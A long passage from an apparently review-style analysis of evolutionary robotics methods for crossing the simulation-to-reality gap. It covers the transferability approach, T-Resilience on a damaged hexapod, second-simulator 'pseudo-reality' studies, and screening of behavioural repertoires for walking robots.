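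Repetition might even have used fewer robot trials. At a 30% success rate, it would take an average of 3.3 trials to get one success, compared with about six for the transferability approach. The two are not strictly equivalent, because every retry needs a complete new search in simulation. The transferability approach tests some controllers early in a search, before they are good at the task, mainly to train the surrogate.

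The 30% is a rough estimate, since three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 10%, at least one of six tries would succeed only 47% of the time, and ten series of six tries would almost never all succeed. The T-maze result would then be strong evidence that the approach does more than try repeatedly. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the true rate is that low.

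The number of successful runs is also weak evidence of how well the surrogate predicts disparity. A run counts as a success once any transferred controller works, even if the surrogate was wrong about all the others. A better test would keep the search and the robot trials the same but shuffle the measured disparities before fitting the surrogate. If the runs succeeded just as quickly, the predictions would not be helping. Another test would be to run controllers that were not used to fit the surrogate and compare their real disparities with the predicted ones.

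### Robust controllers that did not transfer

Jakobi's noise-based method did no better on the real robot than simulation alone. However, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux admit that their re-implementation of the method was incomplete, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to his idea.

The noise-based controllers, which evolved under variation, unsurprisingly solved 83% of the varied simulations, but seven of the ten runs failed on the robot. The transferability approach did best on the robot, with all ten runs producing a controller that worked in the real maze, even though its controllers solved only 19% of the varied simulations, the lowest share of the three methods.

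One explanation is that the variations did not include the error that mattered. For example, a controller can cope with a wide range of sensor noise and still rely on the robot turning slightly faster than it really does, if every simulation has that error. A controller also doesn't need to work in most of the simulated variations to work on one robot in one maze. The transferability approach selects for agreement with that robot and maze, so its controllers could be quite narrow.

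The low score may therefore indicate that the controllers that succeeded are fragile. If a change in lighting or a weaker battery makes the real maze behave more like one of the varied simulations, a controller that fails in 81% of them might stop working, and a single successful transfer would not reveal that risk.

The comparison covers only three methods and compares them as groups, so it does not show whether the more robust controllers within a group were more or less likely to transfer than the rest. The incomplete re-implementation also weakens the result, because better-chosen variations might have produced controllers that were robust in simulation and successful on the robot. The experiment does show that a high score across some set of varied simulations does not guarantee transfer, and the choice of variations matters at least as much as their number.

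### T-Resilience on a damaged hexapod

The quadruped and the e-puck were intact, so their simulators had only the usual inaccuracies. Koos and colleagues widened the gap between simulation and reality by damaging the robot and leaving its simulator unchanged. They call their version of the approach T-Resilience, for "transferability-based resilience".

The hexapod has 18 motors and a controller with 24 parameters. Each parameter can take five values, which gives about 60 quadrillion possible gaits, too many to map as Mouret's team mapped the quadruped. Each run evolved 100 gaits for 1,000 generations in simulation and used 25 robot trials. A run took about 19 minutes, about six of them on the robot.

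Koos and colleagues tested the intact robot and five kinds of damage, with five runs in each condition, and compared T-Resilience with three other ways of learning to walk:

- Local search made random changes to a gait on the robot and kept the ones that helped.
- A policy-gradient method tried small variations around the current gait on the robot to estimate which direction of change would improve it.
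- A self-modelling method followed an algorithm by Josh Bongard and colleagues. The robot makes about 15 simple movements, an evolutionary algorithm looks for a model of the body that explains what happened, and the robot then evolves a gait in that model.

The team did not test the last two methods on the final two kinds of damage because those methods had already done badly. The comparison still required running about 4,000 different controllers on the real robot. During learning, every method relied on the robot's own sensors. For the final results, the team measured distances with an external motion-capture system, so a gait could not score well just by causing errors in the onboard camera's measurements.

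The table gives the distance covered in three seconds. The T-Resilience and local search figures are medians, calculated from the differences that Koos and colleagues report.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | T-Resilience | Local search, about 25 trials | Local search, about 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 cm | 76 cm | 17 cm | 31 cm |
| Left middle leg unpowered | 26 cm | 61 cm | 27 cm | 28 cm |
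| Front right leg shortened | 25 cm | 45 cm | 16 cm | 27 cm |
| Right hind leg missing | 0 cm | 30 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm |
| Right middle leg missing | 15 cm | 65 cm | 19 cm | 23 cm |
| Right middle and left front legs missing | 10 cm | 45 cm | 27 cm | 35 cm |

T-Resilience beat the hand-designed gait after every kind of damage, with a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest that this kind of two-sided test can give with five runs. After the same number of trials on the damaged robot, T-Resilience also produced significantly faster gaits than local search, except when the hind leg was missing. When both methods had the same total time, the differences for the shortened leg and the missing hind leg were not significant.

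The intact robot is the most informative case for detecting simulator exploits, because there was no damage to explain a mismatch. T-Resilience started from random gaits and nearly matched a gait that an engineer had designed for this robot. The self-modelling method, which optimised its final gait in simulation without any estimate of disparity, reached a median of only 12 cm or 4 cm, depending on the version. Its gaits worked well in the model, but some made the real robot fall over or go backwards. Koos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reality gap.

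That comparison is less clean than the one on the quadruped, because the self-modelling method had to learn its own model of the robot and sometimes got the body shape wrong. A poor gait could therefore come from a bad body model rather than from an exploit of the physics engine. The missing comparison is a search in the hand-made simulator T-Resilience used, without the disparity objective, followed by a trial of the winning controller on the robot. It would have shown how many of the intact robot's failures the disparity estimates prevented.

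Local search and the policy-gradient method use no simulator, so beating them shows mainly that a simulator is useful when robot trials are scarce. On the intact hexapod, T-Resilience covered 4.5 times the distance that local search did with about the same number of trials. On the quadruped, the advantage over learning directly on the robot had been uncertain. The two robots differ in many respects, but this difference in results makes sense, because 20 or so trials can explore the quadruped's two parameters much more thoroughly than the hexapod's 24. In preliminary experiments, starting the other methods from the hand-designed gait instead of from random parameters did not improve their results, so a bad start was not the only reason they did worse.

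### Where T-Resilience struggled

Losing a hind leg caused the most trouble. Most fast six-legged gaits are unstable without that leg, and the robot tipped over in about half of its 25 trials. The software ignored those trials, so the surrogate learned from only the remaining dozen or so. This seems wasteful, since a fall is good evidence that the simulator was wrong about a gait. One way to use the falls would have been to assign each a high disparity, though how high is not obvious.

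Randomly choosing which gaits to test made this worse, because the population included many fast gaits with low transferability. Nearly all of these failed on a robot without a hind leg, and each further failure added little information. Speed also conflicted directly with transferability, because the simulated robot ran fastest when it used the leg that the real one had lost. Koos and colleagues conclude that the damaged robot's stability differed too much from the simulated robot's for the method to find good gaits in the time available. They suggest updating the simulator in such cases, and accept that the method might find no satisfactory gait for some kinds of damage. Losing a middle leg, which matters less for balance, caused no such difficulty, and T-Resilience reached 65 cm.

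The robot's camera-based distance estimates were another source of error, and were sometimes far off for the hand-designed gait. With a middle leg missing, the robot covered 15 cm according to motion capture but only 4 cm according to its own camera. With a middle leg unpowered, the figures were 26 and 17 cm. T-Resilience accepted a gait only if its estimated disparity was within 10 cm, so an error of 9 or 11 cm could make a correctly simulated gait look like a failure. The camera was still accurate enough to detect damage. It measured 75 cm for the hand-designed gait on the intact robot and at most 26 cm after any damage.

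Controllers can exploit sensor errors just as they exploit errors in a physics engine. In several runs, local search found gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate how far the robot had moved. T-Resilience was less vulnerable because it used the measured distance only to check the simulator's prediction. If the camera reports 90 cm and the simulator predicted 30 cm, the gait gets a high disparity and the search avoids it. The method cannot determine whether the camera or the simulator was wrong, but it doesn't need to in order to find a working gait.

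The gaits that T-Resilience rejected after damage therefore include some that depend on a missing leg and some that confuse the camera, as well as any that exploit faults in the simulator.

### A humanoid robot

A two-legged robot is a harder test in one respect, because small irregularities in its step can easily make it fall. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) applied the transferability approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid. Its controller was a central pattern generator, modelled on the circuits that produce rhythmic movement in animals. The search optimised predicted transferability together with several measures of walking in simulation.

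Cully and Mouret list this among the successful uses of the approach and say that none of the walking studies, on two, four or six legs, needed more than 25 tests on the robot. Success with so few tests makes it more plausible that the approach can cope with robots that fall easily. It does not show how many of the controllers the search avoided were exploits. That would be particularly hard to find out on a humanoid, because a controller that gains speed from a contact error in the simulator and one that simply loses its balance may both make the real robot fall within a few steps.

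## Evidence from experiments where a second simulator stands in for reality

An experimenter using a real robot learns the true disparity of only the few controllers tested on it. The surrogate's other predictions go unchecked, and repeating the whole search dozens of times to compare versions of the method would take too long. Some researchers therefore evolve controllers in a fast simulator and use a more accurate one in place of the robot. During the search, the algorithm may use the accurate simulator only about as often as it could have used a robot. Afterwards, the experimenter can run every controller in both simulators and compare each one's true disparity with the surrogate's estimate.

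### A walking robot with two servo models

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux included such an experiment in their 2013 journal article, using two simulators that differed only in how they modelled the servos, the motors that move the robot's joints. The best controllers in the simple simulator covered about 14,000 mm, but the maximum in the accurate one was 1,300 to 1,400 mm. That tenfold gap is much larger than the gap for the real quadruped, where controllers evolved only in simulation went about three times as far in the simulator as on the robot.

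The cause of a failure is known here, unlike in the robot experiments. If a controller covers 14,000 mm, most of that distance is due to the simple servo model, so the controller is certainly exploiting the simulator.

After 25 transfers, which here means 25 runs in the accurate simulator, the correlation between estimated and true disparity was 0.76, so the estimates accounted for a little over half of the variation in true disparity. The correlation was no better after 45 transfers (0.74). This is encouraging for anyone with little robot time, but it also suggests that more trials would not fix the remaining errors, which may come from the descriptors or from the way the surrogate averages its data.

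The estimated disparity was too high for good controllers and too low for the worst ones. Inverse distance weighting tends to produce these errors because averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle.

Estimates that are pulled toward the average can still give a rough ranking, but they cause errors when a threshold decides which controllers to accept. Suppose the average disparity is 2, and each estimate falls halfway between a controller's true disparity and that average. With a strict threshold of 1.5, a controller with a true disparity of 1.2 gets an estimate of 1.6 and is rejected, although it should pass. With a lenient threshold of 2.5, a controller with a true disparity of 2.9 gets an estimate of 2.45 and is accepted, although it should fail. A strict threshold therefore rejects some good controllers, which is a particular problem for a repertoire, and a lenient one accepts some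 that exploit the simulator. Real estimates also contain irregular errors, so some exploits could pass a strict threshold as well.

The correlation of 0.76 may also be higher than it would be for subtler exploits. If a controller covers 14,000 mm in one simulator and at most 1,400 mm in the other, the two paths must end more than 12 metres apart. Simulated distance alone would identify the worst exploits here, but it would be much less useful for detecting a gait that gained only a fifth of its speed from a simulator error.

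A more basic limitation is that the two simulators had the same contact model. Errors in simulated foot contact probably caused much of the gap on the real quadruped, but a gait that exploited them would benefit equally in both simulators. Its disparity would be low, so it would count as a success. The study therefore measures how well a surrogate learns the effects of a different servo model, and the surrogate could be more or less accurate on a real floor.

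### Comparing versions of the method

The second simulator is probably more reliable for comparing versions of the method, since every version faces the same artificial gap. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux varied how they measured disparity and the similarity between controllers, whether they rewarded diversity, and which controllers they transferred.

The best combination compared whole trajectories to measure disparity but used only a few features to measure similarity. Disparity compares two runs of the same controller, and the full path contains more information about where they diverge than the final distance does. Similarity determines how far the result of one trial applies to other controllers. With only 25 trials, a very detailed description could make every untested controller look unlike all the tested ones, and the estimates would then move towards a plain average.

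Removing the diversity objective made the results much worse, probably because the population then settles on one kind of gait, so the transfers all test that kind and give the surrogate no data on the others. On the real quadruped, however, diversity did not help a search that used no robot data. Diversity seems to be useful mainly in combination with the disparity estimate, which the algorithm can use to choose among the different gaits.

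Transferring the most unusual controller in the population worked less well than transferring one picked at random from those sufficiently different from the controllers already tested. The most unusual controller often has few close neighbours, so its result applies to few others. A random choice still avoids repeating old tests but spreads the trials more widely. This is a reason to doubt the rule that Mouret and colleagues describe for the real quadruped, which was to test the most different controller each time. It is less clear which rule is better for finding rare exploits, because the stand-in study compared the rules by overall result, not by how many kinds of exploit they found.

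### Overfitting as a rival explanation

In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari compare the reality gap to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In the same way, a controller can adapt so closely to the conditions in which it evolved that it does worse in any others, even if those others are no more complex or realistic. They therefore challenge the common view that performance drops on real robots because simulation is too simple.

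Their experiments used swarms of e-pucks, the small wheeled robots from the T-maze study, and two tasks. In one, the robots carried virtual objects to a nest. In the other, they had to gather on one of two black areas. One design method, EvoStick, evolves neural networks. Another, Vanilla, builds controllers by combining behaviours written in advance by a person, such as moving towards a light. Earlier work had found that EvoStick did better than Vanilla in simulation but worse on 20 real robots.

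Ligot and Birattari found, by trial and error, a second simulation model that reproduced this reversal. They call such a model a "pseudo-reality". Theirs differed from the original only in the amount of noise. They tripled the noise in the wheel speeds, raised the noise in the light sensors from 0.05 to 0.90, and slightly increased the chance that a robot would fail to locate a neighbour.

Ligot and Birattari conclude that performance can drop even when the stand-in model is not the more complex of the two. They generated controllers on each model and evaluated them on both, because the second model has more noise and a drop from the first to the second might only show that the second is harder. If so, controllers designed on the second model should have no trouble with the first. In another experiment, they replaced the hand-picked second model with many models sampled at random around the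 original, and got similar results.

Ligot and Birattari (2022) later tested this argument on real robots in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They generated 80 controllers with two design methods, EvoStick and Chocolate (an improved version of Vanilla), using the original simulation model for half and the noisier one for the other half. They then tested each controller once on 20 e-pucks. The drop in score from simulation to reality depended heavily on the design method and hardly at all on the model. Chocolate's controllers scored 29% lower in reality with the original model and 25% lower with the noisier one, while EvoStick's scored 81% and 86% lower.

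This fits the overfitting explanation well, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the simulator's physics. The two models were the same simulator with different noise settings, so they shared all its other errors. If EvoStick's networks exploited one of those errors, they would fail on the real robots whichever model they evolved in.

Hasselmann and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of evolving neural networks in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, and included a simple random walk that was not optimised. They judged the simulator to be reasonably faithful based on the random walk's performance in simulation and reality, and attributed the larger drops of other methods to overfitting. But a random walk would rarely trigger a specific flaw in a simulator, whereas an evolutionary search might find it and use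 it constantly. We would therefore expect a small difference for the random walk whether the other methods overfitted or exploited such a flaw.

If controllers overfit, a search can also go on for too long. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) report that, beyond a certain point, further optimisation in simulation made robot swarm controllers worse in reality, which they call "overdesign". The obvious remedy is to stop the search earlier.

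Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested early stopping on their quadruped. They transferred controllers every five generations, which should have shown whether there was a good moment to stop evolution. They concluded that undoing the overfitting was not enough to close the reality gap.

The maps of the quadruped's search space support them. The corner where simulation and robot disagreed most contains gaits that no search had selected, so overfitting cannot explain why those gaits failed. The simulator was wrong about that whole region. An algorithm that moves towards it goes the wrong way from the start, so stopping the search early helps little.

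The two groups may both be right about their own robots. An e-puck rolls on two wheels, which are fairly easy to simulate, but EvoStick's networks have 50 connections that can adapt to small details of the simulated sensors. The quadruped has complicated contacts with the floor, but its controller has only two parameters, which leave much less room for fine adjustment. A hexapod controller with 36 parameters could suffer both from complicated floor contacts and from adapting too closely to the simulator.

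Screening with a second simulator takes no robot time and should often expose controllers that are overfitted to the first, even if the second is no more realistic. However, only a robot trial can expose a controller that exploits a physical error present in both simulators.

### How well a second simulator predicts real performance

Ligot and Birattari tested this kind of prediction on 1,021 swarm controllers from seven earlier studies, all with known results on real e-pucks. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 tasks. The researchers ran each one in the model used to design it and in the noisier model, and compared the scores with the real ones. They measured the error as

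error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

The median error was 1.0 for the original model and 0.26 for the noisier one. If the swarm really collected 10 objects, an error of 1.0 could mean a prediction of 20, and an error of 0.26 a prediction of about 15.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the neural networks. For them, the original model had a median error of almost 26, equivalent to predicting about 61 objects instead of 10. The noisier model reduced this to 1. For controllers built from ready-made behaviours, the errors were already small and fell only from 0.1 to 0.09.

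The second model was much less useful for choosing between controllers. Ligot and Birattari took 43,520 pairs of controllers and asked which one in each pair would do better on the robots.

| Pairs compared | Original model correct | Noisier model correct |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 47% | 54% |
| Different kinds of design method | 51% | 67% |
| Same kind of design method | 45% | 46% |

The noisier model often predicted correctly that an evolved network would do worse than a controller built from ready-made behaviours. When both controllers came from the same kind of method, the noisier model and the original model were each right less than half the time. This is a serious weakness for screening a repertoire, where one algorithm has produced all the controllers in the same format. Ligot and Birattari point out that controllers from the same kind of method often have similar real scores,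 so a wrong choice tends to make less difference to performance. A controller in a repertoire that exploits the simulator might be easier to detect, since it could fail completely in reality while its neighbours work.

They also tried running each controller in several models with randomly chosen noise levels and taking the median score. The median error fell from 0.41 with one random model to about 0.30 with 50, and using 500 gave no further improvement. There was almost no correlation between how much a random model differed from the original and how well it predicted real performance, so making a model very different isn't enough to make it a good stand-in.

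The noisier model also relied partly on robot data, because Ligot and Birattari had chosen it to reproduce a known result from real e-pucks. Every controller in the larger test ran on the same type of robot, so someone with a walking robot would have to find another suitable second model, and would need some results from real robots to do so.

Ligot and Birattari suggest that predictors like theirs could replace some of the robot trials in the transferability approach, but they do not expect such predictors ever to replace robot experiments entirely. The 2025 review *Towards applied swarm robotics* describes pseudo-reality as a possible partial remedy that cannot guarantee reliability on real robots.

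### A second simulator as a check before robot trials

A legged robot can fall and break, so it helps to reject bad controllers before they reach it. In *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016), Eaton evolved ball-kicking movements for the Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot, in the V-REP simulator, which used the Bullet physics engine. Eaton then tested the kicks in Webots, which uses a different engine, ODE, before running them on the robot. The idea is that two simulators are unlikely to have the same weaknesses. For example, V-REP had known errors in the centre of mass of some of the Nao's parts, and a kick that depended on those errors might fail in Webots.

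To test the procedure, Eaton randomly picked ten kicks from one evolutionary run. Each had been the best of its generation and worked well in V-REP. Eaton ran all ten on the robot, including those that Webots would have ruled out.

| Behaviour in Webots | Number of kicks | Behaviour on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable |
| Fell in one test or was clearly unsteady | 3 | 2 fell, 1 kicked well but was unsteady at the end |
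| Consistently unstable | 2 | Both unstable |

If the robot had run only the five kicks that were stable in Webots, it would have had one failure instead of at least five. The check would also have rejected one unsteady kick that more or less worked. These results are promising, but ten kicks are very few. If the unsteady kick counts as a success, four of the five stable kicks worked, compared with one of the other five, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The ten kicks also came from a single run, so they may have been closely related. Eaton also ran the robot more slowly than the simulations, partly because slower movements transferred better.

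The main advantage of checking a repertoire in a second simulator is that it needs no robot trials, so it could cover every controller. But when kicks failed in Webots, it was because the robot fell over or wobbled. Some of these kicks may have exploited an error in V-REP, while others may have been so finely balanced that any change would upset them. Rejecting both kinds is sensible when the aim is to protect the robot, but the experimenter still won't know whether V-REP needs fixing.

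One kick passed in both simulators and worked on the robot, but was unsteady as the robot came to rest. Eaton suspects that the real floor's friction differed from the values used in V-REP and Webots. If both simulators had the wrong friction, a kick that depended on that friction could pass in both and still fail on the robot.

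## Screening a whole walking repertoire with a few robot trials

A robot needs more than one gait to get around a room, because it must turn as well as walk forwards. Cully and Mouret's *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* describes TBR-Evolution (Transferability-based Behavioral Repertoire Evolution), which evolves several hundred controllers for a hexapod in a single simulated search. It uses 60 short trials on the real robot to steer the search away from controllers that would behave differently there than in simulation.

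Each controller is a fixed rhythm with 24 parameters and takes no steering commands. It runs for three seconds, and its endpoint is where the centre of the robot's body ends up on the floor. The repertoire should hold a controller for every endpoint the robot can reach. A planner can then draw a path of straight lines and arcs and follow it by running stored controllers in sequence. Cully and Mouret preferred this to a single steerable controller, which is harder to evolve and needs testing in many directions. TBR-Evolution can also store gaits that other searches throw away, such as the many turning gaits a robot usually comes across while learning to walk straight ahead.

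### Three objectives

TBR-Evolution compares each controller with its 15 neighbours, meaning the controllers with the nearest simulated endpoints in the current population and the repertoire. It uses them to calculate three objectives:

- **Novelty** is the average distance between the controller's endpoint and those of its neighbours. It is high where few gaits end up.
- **Local quality rank** is the number of neighbours with a better quality score, so a lower rank is better.
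- **Local transferability rank** is the number of neighbours with a smaller predicted mismatch between simulation and robot. Again, lower is better.

Quality depends on which way the robot faces when it stops. The planner needs to know this because the robot starts its next movement facing in that direction. Cully and Mouret wanted the robot to travel along an arc and finish facing along the arc's tangent. To reach a point 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, for example, the robot should turn by about 74 degrees. A controller that turns the simulated robot by only 64 degrees has an orientation error of 10 degrees.

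Local ranks avoid one problem with applying the original transferability approach to a repertoire. If sharp turns transfer less well than straight walking, a single threshold for the whole search could remove all of them. With local ranks, a sharp turn competes only with gaits that end up nearby, so the most transferable sharp turn still does well. But a rank only compares a controller with its neighbours, so one controller will still come first even if the whole group depends on the same simulator error.

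### Predicting the mismatch from foot contacts

Every 50 generations, the algorithm picks a controller at random from the population or the repertoire and runs it on the robot, whose depth camera estimates the real endpoint. The disparity is the distance between the real and simulated endpoints. If the simulator predicts a point 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, and the robot stops 31 cm ahead and 18 cm to the right, the disparity is 15 cm.

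As in T-Resilience, the surrogate model is a support vector regression that predicts disparity from the simulated foot contacts. The controller updates the motors every 30 milliseconds. If the contact list used the same interval, a three-second trial would produce 600 yes-or-no values.

Because the prediction is a weighted sum of these values, the model could learn that disparities tend to be large when, for example, the left middle foot is down late in the trial, but not that two contacts produce a large disparity only when they occur together. With hundreds of inputs and at most 60 measurements, many sets of weights would also fit the data about equally well, so predictions for unfamiliar contact patterns are unreliable.

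The contact list also leaves out how far each leg swings while its foot is down, so the surrogate cannot distinguish two gaits with the same footfalls but different strides, even if only the longer stride makes the real foot slip. It can therefore miss exploits that depend on badly simulated slippage.

### Which controller the repertoire keeps

A new controller enters the repertoire if its novelty is above 10 cm. It can also replace the stored controller whose endpoint is nearest to its own. If the new controller's predicted disparity is above 5 cm, the algorithm keeps whichever of the two has the lower predicted disparity. If that disparity is below 5 cm, the algorithm keeps the one with the better quality. Cully and Mouret put transferability first because a controller that transfers badly may not reproduce its simulated quality on the robot.

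Suppose the repertoire holds controller A, and the search then finds B, C and D, in that order, with almost the same endpoint.

| Controller | Predicted disparity | Orientation error in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A (stored) | 22 cm | 3° |
| B | 9 cm | 20° |
| C | 4 cm | 12° |
| D | 3 cm | 15° |

B is above the threshold, so it is compared with A on predicted disparity and replaces A, even though B finishes facing 20 degrees off course. C is below the threshold, so it is compared with B on orientation and replaces B. D is also below the threshold, but its orientation is worse than C's, so C stays. MAP-Elites, which compares only simulated quality, would have kept A throughout.

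In the published pseudo-code, however, a controller of worse quality can still replace another if its predicted disparity is better, so D would replace C. If the search then produced C again, its better quality would let it replace D. Cully and Mouret say they introduced the priority rule to prevent such cycles, so the pseudo-code may contain a mistake.

All these decisions depend on predictions. If the surrogate was wrong about A, the repertoire has lost a good controller and won't get it back unless the search happens to find it again. The algorithm also refits the surrogate after each robot trial, so the number of controllers predicted to be transferable goes up or down during a run.

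### Exploits at the robot's sides

Cully and Mouret first tested the algorithm entirely in simulation, with the transferability objective switched off, in 40 runs of a million trials each. The resulting repertoires were very good in simulation. On average, a point in the main target area was about 2 cm from the nearest stored endpoint, and the median orientation error was below 1.7 degrees. For comparison, they ran a separate search for each of 100 targets. The controller that came closest to each target missed it by about 3 cm on average, with an orientation error of more than 15 degrees.

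The results were worse far from the starting point and directly to the robot's sides. To finish close beside its starting point, the robot has to follow a very tight arc, which these controllers cannot produce, yet some simulated robots finished there. Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Repertoire Learning in Robotics*, call most of the behaviours in these difficult regions "degenerated" but do not say what was wrong with them. The 2016 journal article *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* explains that these behaviours relied on simulator inaccuracies that allowed movements impossible in reality.

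This suggests where exploits collect in a repertoire, but the evidence is limited. Neither article describes the movements or identifies the errors behind them, and this experiment included no robot trials. The explanation is plausible mainly because the controllers should not have been able to reach some of these places.

It also fits how the algorithm works. Straight ahead of the robot, an exploit competes with many ordinary gaits and survives only if it finishes facing in a better direction than they do. At the sides it has hardly any competition. The novelty objective rewards it for reaching a place where few other gaits end up, and the repertoire stores it for the same reason. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, explain that an archive of this kind accepts the first solution of each new type whatever its quality. In Cully and Mouret's version, a better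 controller can replace that solution later, but if no ordinary gait can reach the same place, only another exploit can replace it.

Turning on the transferability objective only partly solves this. The surrogate can help the algorithm replace an exploit with a less extreme one, but entry to the repertoire depends only on novelty. A controller with a predicted disparity of 60 cm can enter if its endpoint is far enough from the others. The algorithm also never removes a controller without replacing it, so once an exploit fills a region, that region stays filled.

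Leaving the region empty would be better, because a planner with no controller for moving directly left could combine two other movements instead of trying to use an exploit. The user could set the planner to ignore any controller whose predicted disparity exceeds some limit, but this would catch the exploit only if the surrogate had learned from robot trials of similar gaits.

Exploits can also make a repertoire look better than it is. Cully and Demiris judge a collection by how much of the descriptor space it covers, how evenly it covers it and how well its solutions perform. If all three measurements come from the simulator, an exploit that fills a gap counts as better coverage. In the simulation-only experiment, two simpler versions of novelty search covered a larger area than Cully and Mouret's algorithm. They suggest this may be because their replacement rule wears away the edge of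 the repertoire, since a better controller slightly further in can replace one at the edge. Cully and Demiris treat this erosion as a defect and propose a way to prevent it, but losing some of the controllers at the edge would be useful where they are exploits.

When a controller fails to transfer, switching to another should work well in front of the robot, where the next controller may end up only a couple of centimetres away. This helps less at the sides, where there are fewer controllers and the nearest alternative may exploit the same error.

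Cully and Demiris report that MAP-Elites later produced better repertoires of turning gaits, and faster, than the simulation-only version of Cully and Mouret's algorithm. But MAP-Elites also fills an empty cell with the first controller that reaches it, so it would keep these exploits.

### Sixty trials on the robot

For the physical experiment, Cully and Mouret did five runs with the transferability objective switched on. Each run evolved a population of 100 controllers for 3,000 generations and used 60 robot trials, or three minutes of walking. Including computing time, a run took about two and a half hours. The runs produced a median of 375 controllers each (range 352 to 394). The surrogate predicted that a median of 217 per run would land within 15 cm of their simulated endpoints.

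To check the results, they divided the areas in front of and behind the robot into 30 parts. In each part, they tested the controller with the lowest predicted disparity, for a total of 150 trials over the five runs. The median disparity was 13.5 cm, and 75% of the controllers landed within 20 cm of the simulated endpoint. Every run had outliers that missed by much more.

The tested movements were 20 to 60 cm long, so the median disparity is about a third of a typical movement's length. Cully and Mouret consider disparities of up to 15 cm "not very large" given the camera's precision, the size of the robot and the looseness of its joints. The planner can also correct for them by replanning from the robot's actual position. However, the repertoire of 375 controllers gives much less precise control than its size would lead one to expect. If stored endpoints are only a few centimetres apart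 and the robot often misses by 13 cm, choosing one controller over its neighbour will make little difference to where the robot ends up.

According to Cully and Mouret, the outliers came from regions that the surrogate modelled badly. Their map of predicted disparity shows that the algorithm failed to find transferable controllers in patches within the reachable area as well as at its edges. They attribute this to the choice of robot trials and suggest testing other selection rules and trial frequencies.

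Random selection could easily cause such gaps, as it could in T-Resilience. If five of the roughly 475 controllers in the repertoire and population share an unusual flaw, 60 random trials would miss all five about half the time. A run with several such groups would probably leave at least one untested.

The 150 test trials also left out the areas directly to the robot's sides, so they cannot show how well the surrogate detected the kind of exploit that filled those areas in the simulation-only experiment. The map shows high predicted disparity at the edges of the repertoire, which is encouraging, but Cully and Mouret did not check those predictions on the robot. High disparity at long range could also have causes other than exploits. For example, if the real robot is 20% slower than the simulated one, it will miss by 4 cm on a 20 cm movement and by 16 cm on an 80 cm movement.

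### Comparison with learning one movement at a time

Cully and Mouret compared the repertoire with a search for a single target, 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. They chose this target because it is harder to reach than a point straight ahead but easier than a U-turn. The single-target search also used the transferability approach, with one robot trial every 50 generations, and they repeated it five times. The repertoire used 60 trials, which is two per controller when divided among the 30 tested controllers. The table shows the repertoire's median disparity of 13.5 cm alongside the results of the single-target search.

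| Robot trials used for the single target | Disparity | p-value against the repertoire's 13.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4 cm | 0.12 |
| 8 | 15.6 cm | 0.23 |
| 14 | 10.6 cm | 0.35 |
| 20 | 4.5 cm | 0.06 |

None of these differences is significant at the 0.05 level. Cully and Mouret accept that statistics are difficult with only five runs, but say the results still show the main tendencies. The overall pattern makes sense because each robot trial in the repertoire trains a surrogate that all the controllers share, so two trials per controller help more than they would in a search for one target. With enough trials on a single target, the specialised search does better.

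They conclude that the single-target search needs four to seven times as many trials per controller to reach a similar accuracy. They base this estimate on finding no significant difference at 8 and 14 trials, but five runs are too few to show that the methods were about equally accurate. They also make the larger claim that the repertoire method is about 25 times faster, but that figure includes controllers they never ran on the robot.

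Loose joints and an imprecise camera, their explanation for the repertoire's 13.5 cm disparity, probably don't account for most of it, at least near this target. The same robot, camera and simulator produced a disparity of only 4.5 cm in the experiment with 20 trials. A more likely cause of the larger disparity is that 60 trials are too few to train a surrogate for such a wide range of gaits.

### How many controllers are usable

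Cully and Mouret estimate that a typical repertoire contains between 100 and 150 usable controllers. They get this estimate by applying the test results to the 217 controllers that the surrogate predicted would land within 15 cm. Half of 217 is about 109 and three quarters is about 163, so the upper end of their range includes controllers that miss by up to 20 cm.

The estimate may be too high because Cully and Mouret tested only the controller with the best prediction in each part of the area. If the predictions are at all accurate, the other controllers will do worse on average. The bias may be smaller than it seems, since they took one controller from every part, including any where even the best prediction was poor. If the predictions are uninformative, the tested controllers are no better than the rest, and about half of the whole repertoire might be usable, but not because of the surrogate.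 Comparing the predicted and real disparities of the 150 tested controllers would help to settle this. Cully and Mouret report the real disparities but not how closely they matched the predictions.

They also did not run an unscreened repertoire on the robot, although the simulation-only experiment had already produced 40 of them. Testing 30 controllers from each of five would have taken another 150 three-second trials. The published results are compatible with a median disparity of 30 cm without screening, which would suggest that screening cut it by more than half. They are also compatible with 15 cm, which would mean that screening made little difference and the simulator was already adequate for most of the tested directions. The single-target comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities because both methods used the transferability approach.

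Measuring only the endpoint also makes the 15 cm limit very lenient for short movements. If the simulated endpoint is 15 cm from the start, a real robot that doesn't move at all will pass. The test trials avoided this by using movements of at least 20 cm, but the 217 controllers came from the whole repertoire and may include some very short movements.

Like the distance measure in T-Resilience, the endpoint measure can miss an exploit if the real robot happens to reach the predicted place by moving differently than in simulation. The planner could still use such a controller on the same floor, but the robot might end up somewhere else on a floor with different friction.

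The direction the robot faces is a more immediate concern. Cully and Mouret included orientation in the quality score because the planner has to chain movements together, but that score comes from the simulator. The disparity measured on the robot includes only position, and they report only position errors for the robot tests. If the robot stops at exactly the right point but faces 30 degrees away from the predicted direction, the disparity is zero. If the next movement is 40 cm long, the robot will then finish about 21 cm from where the planner expected, even if it carries out that movement perfectly. Including the real heading in the disparity would expose this kind of failure without extra robot trials.

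## Screening repertoires by varying the simulated physics

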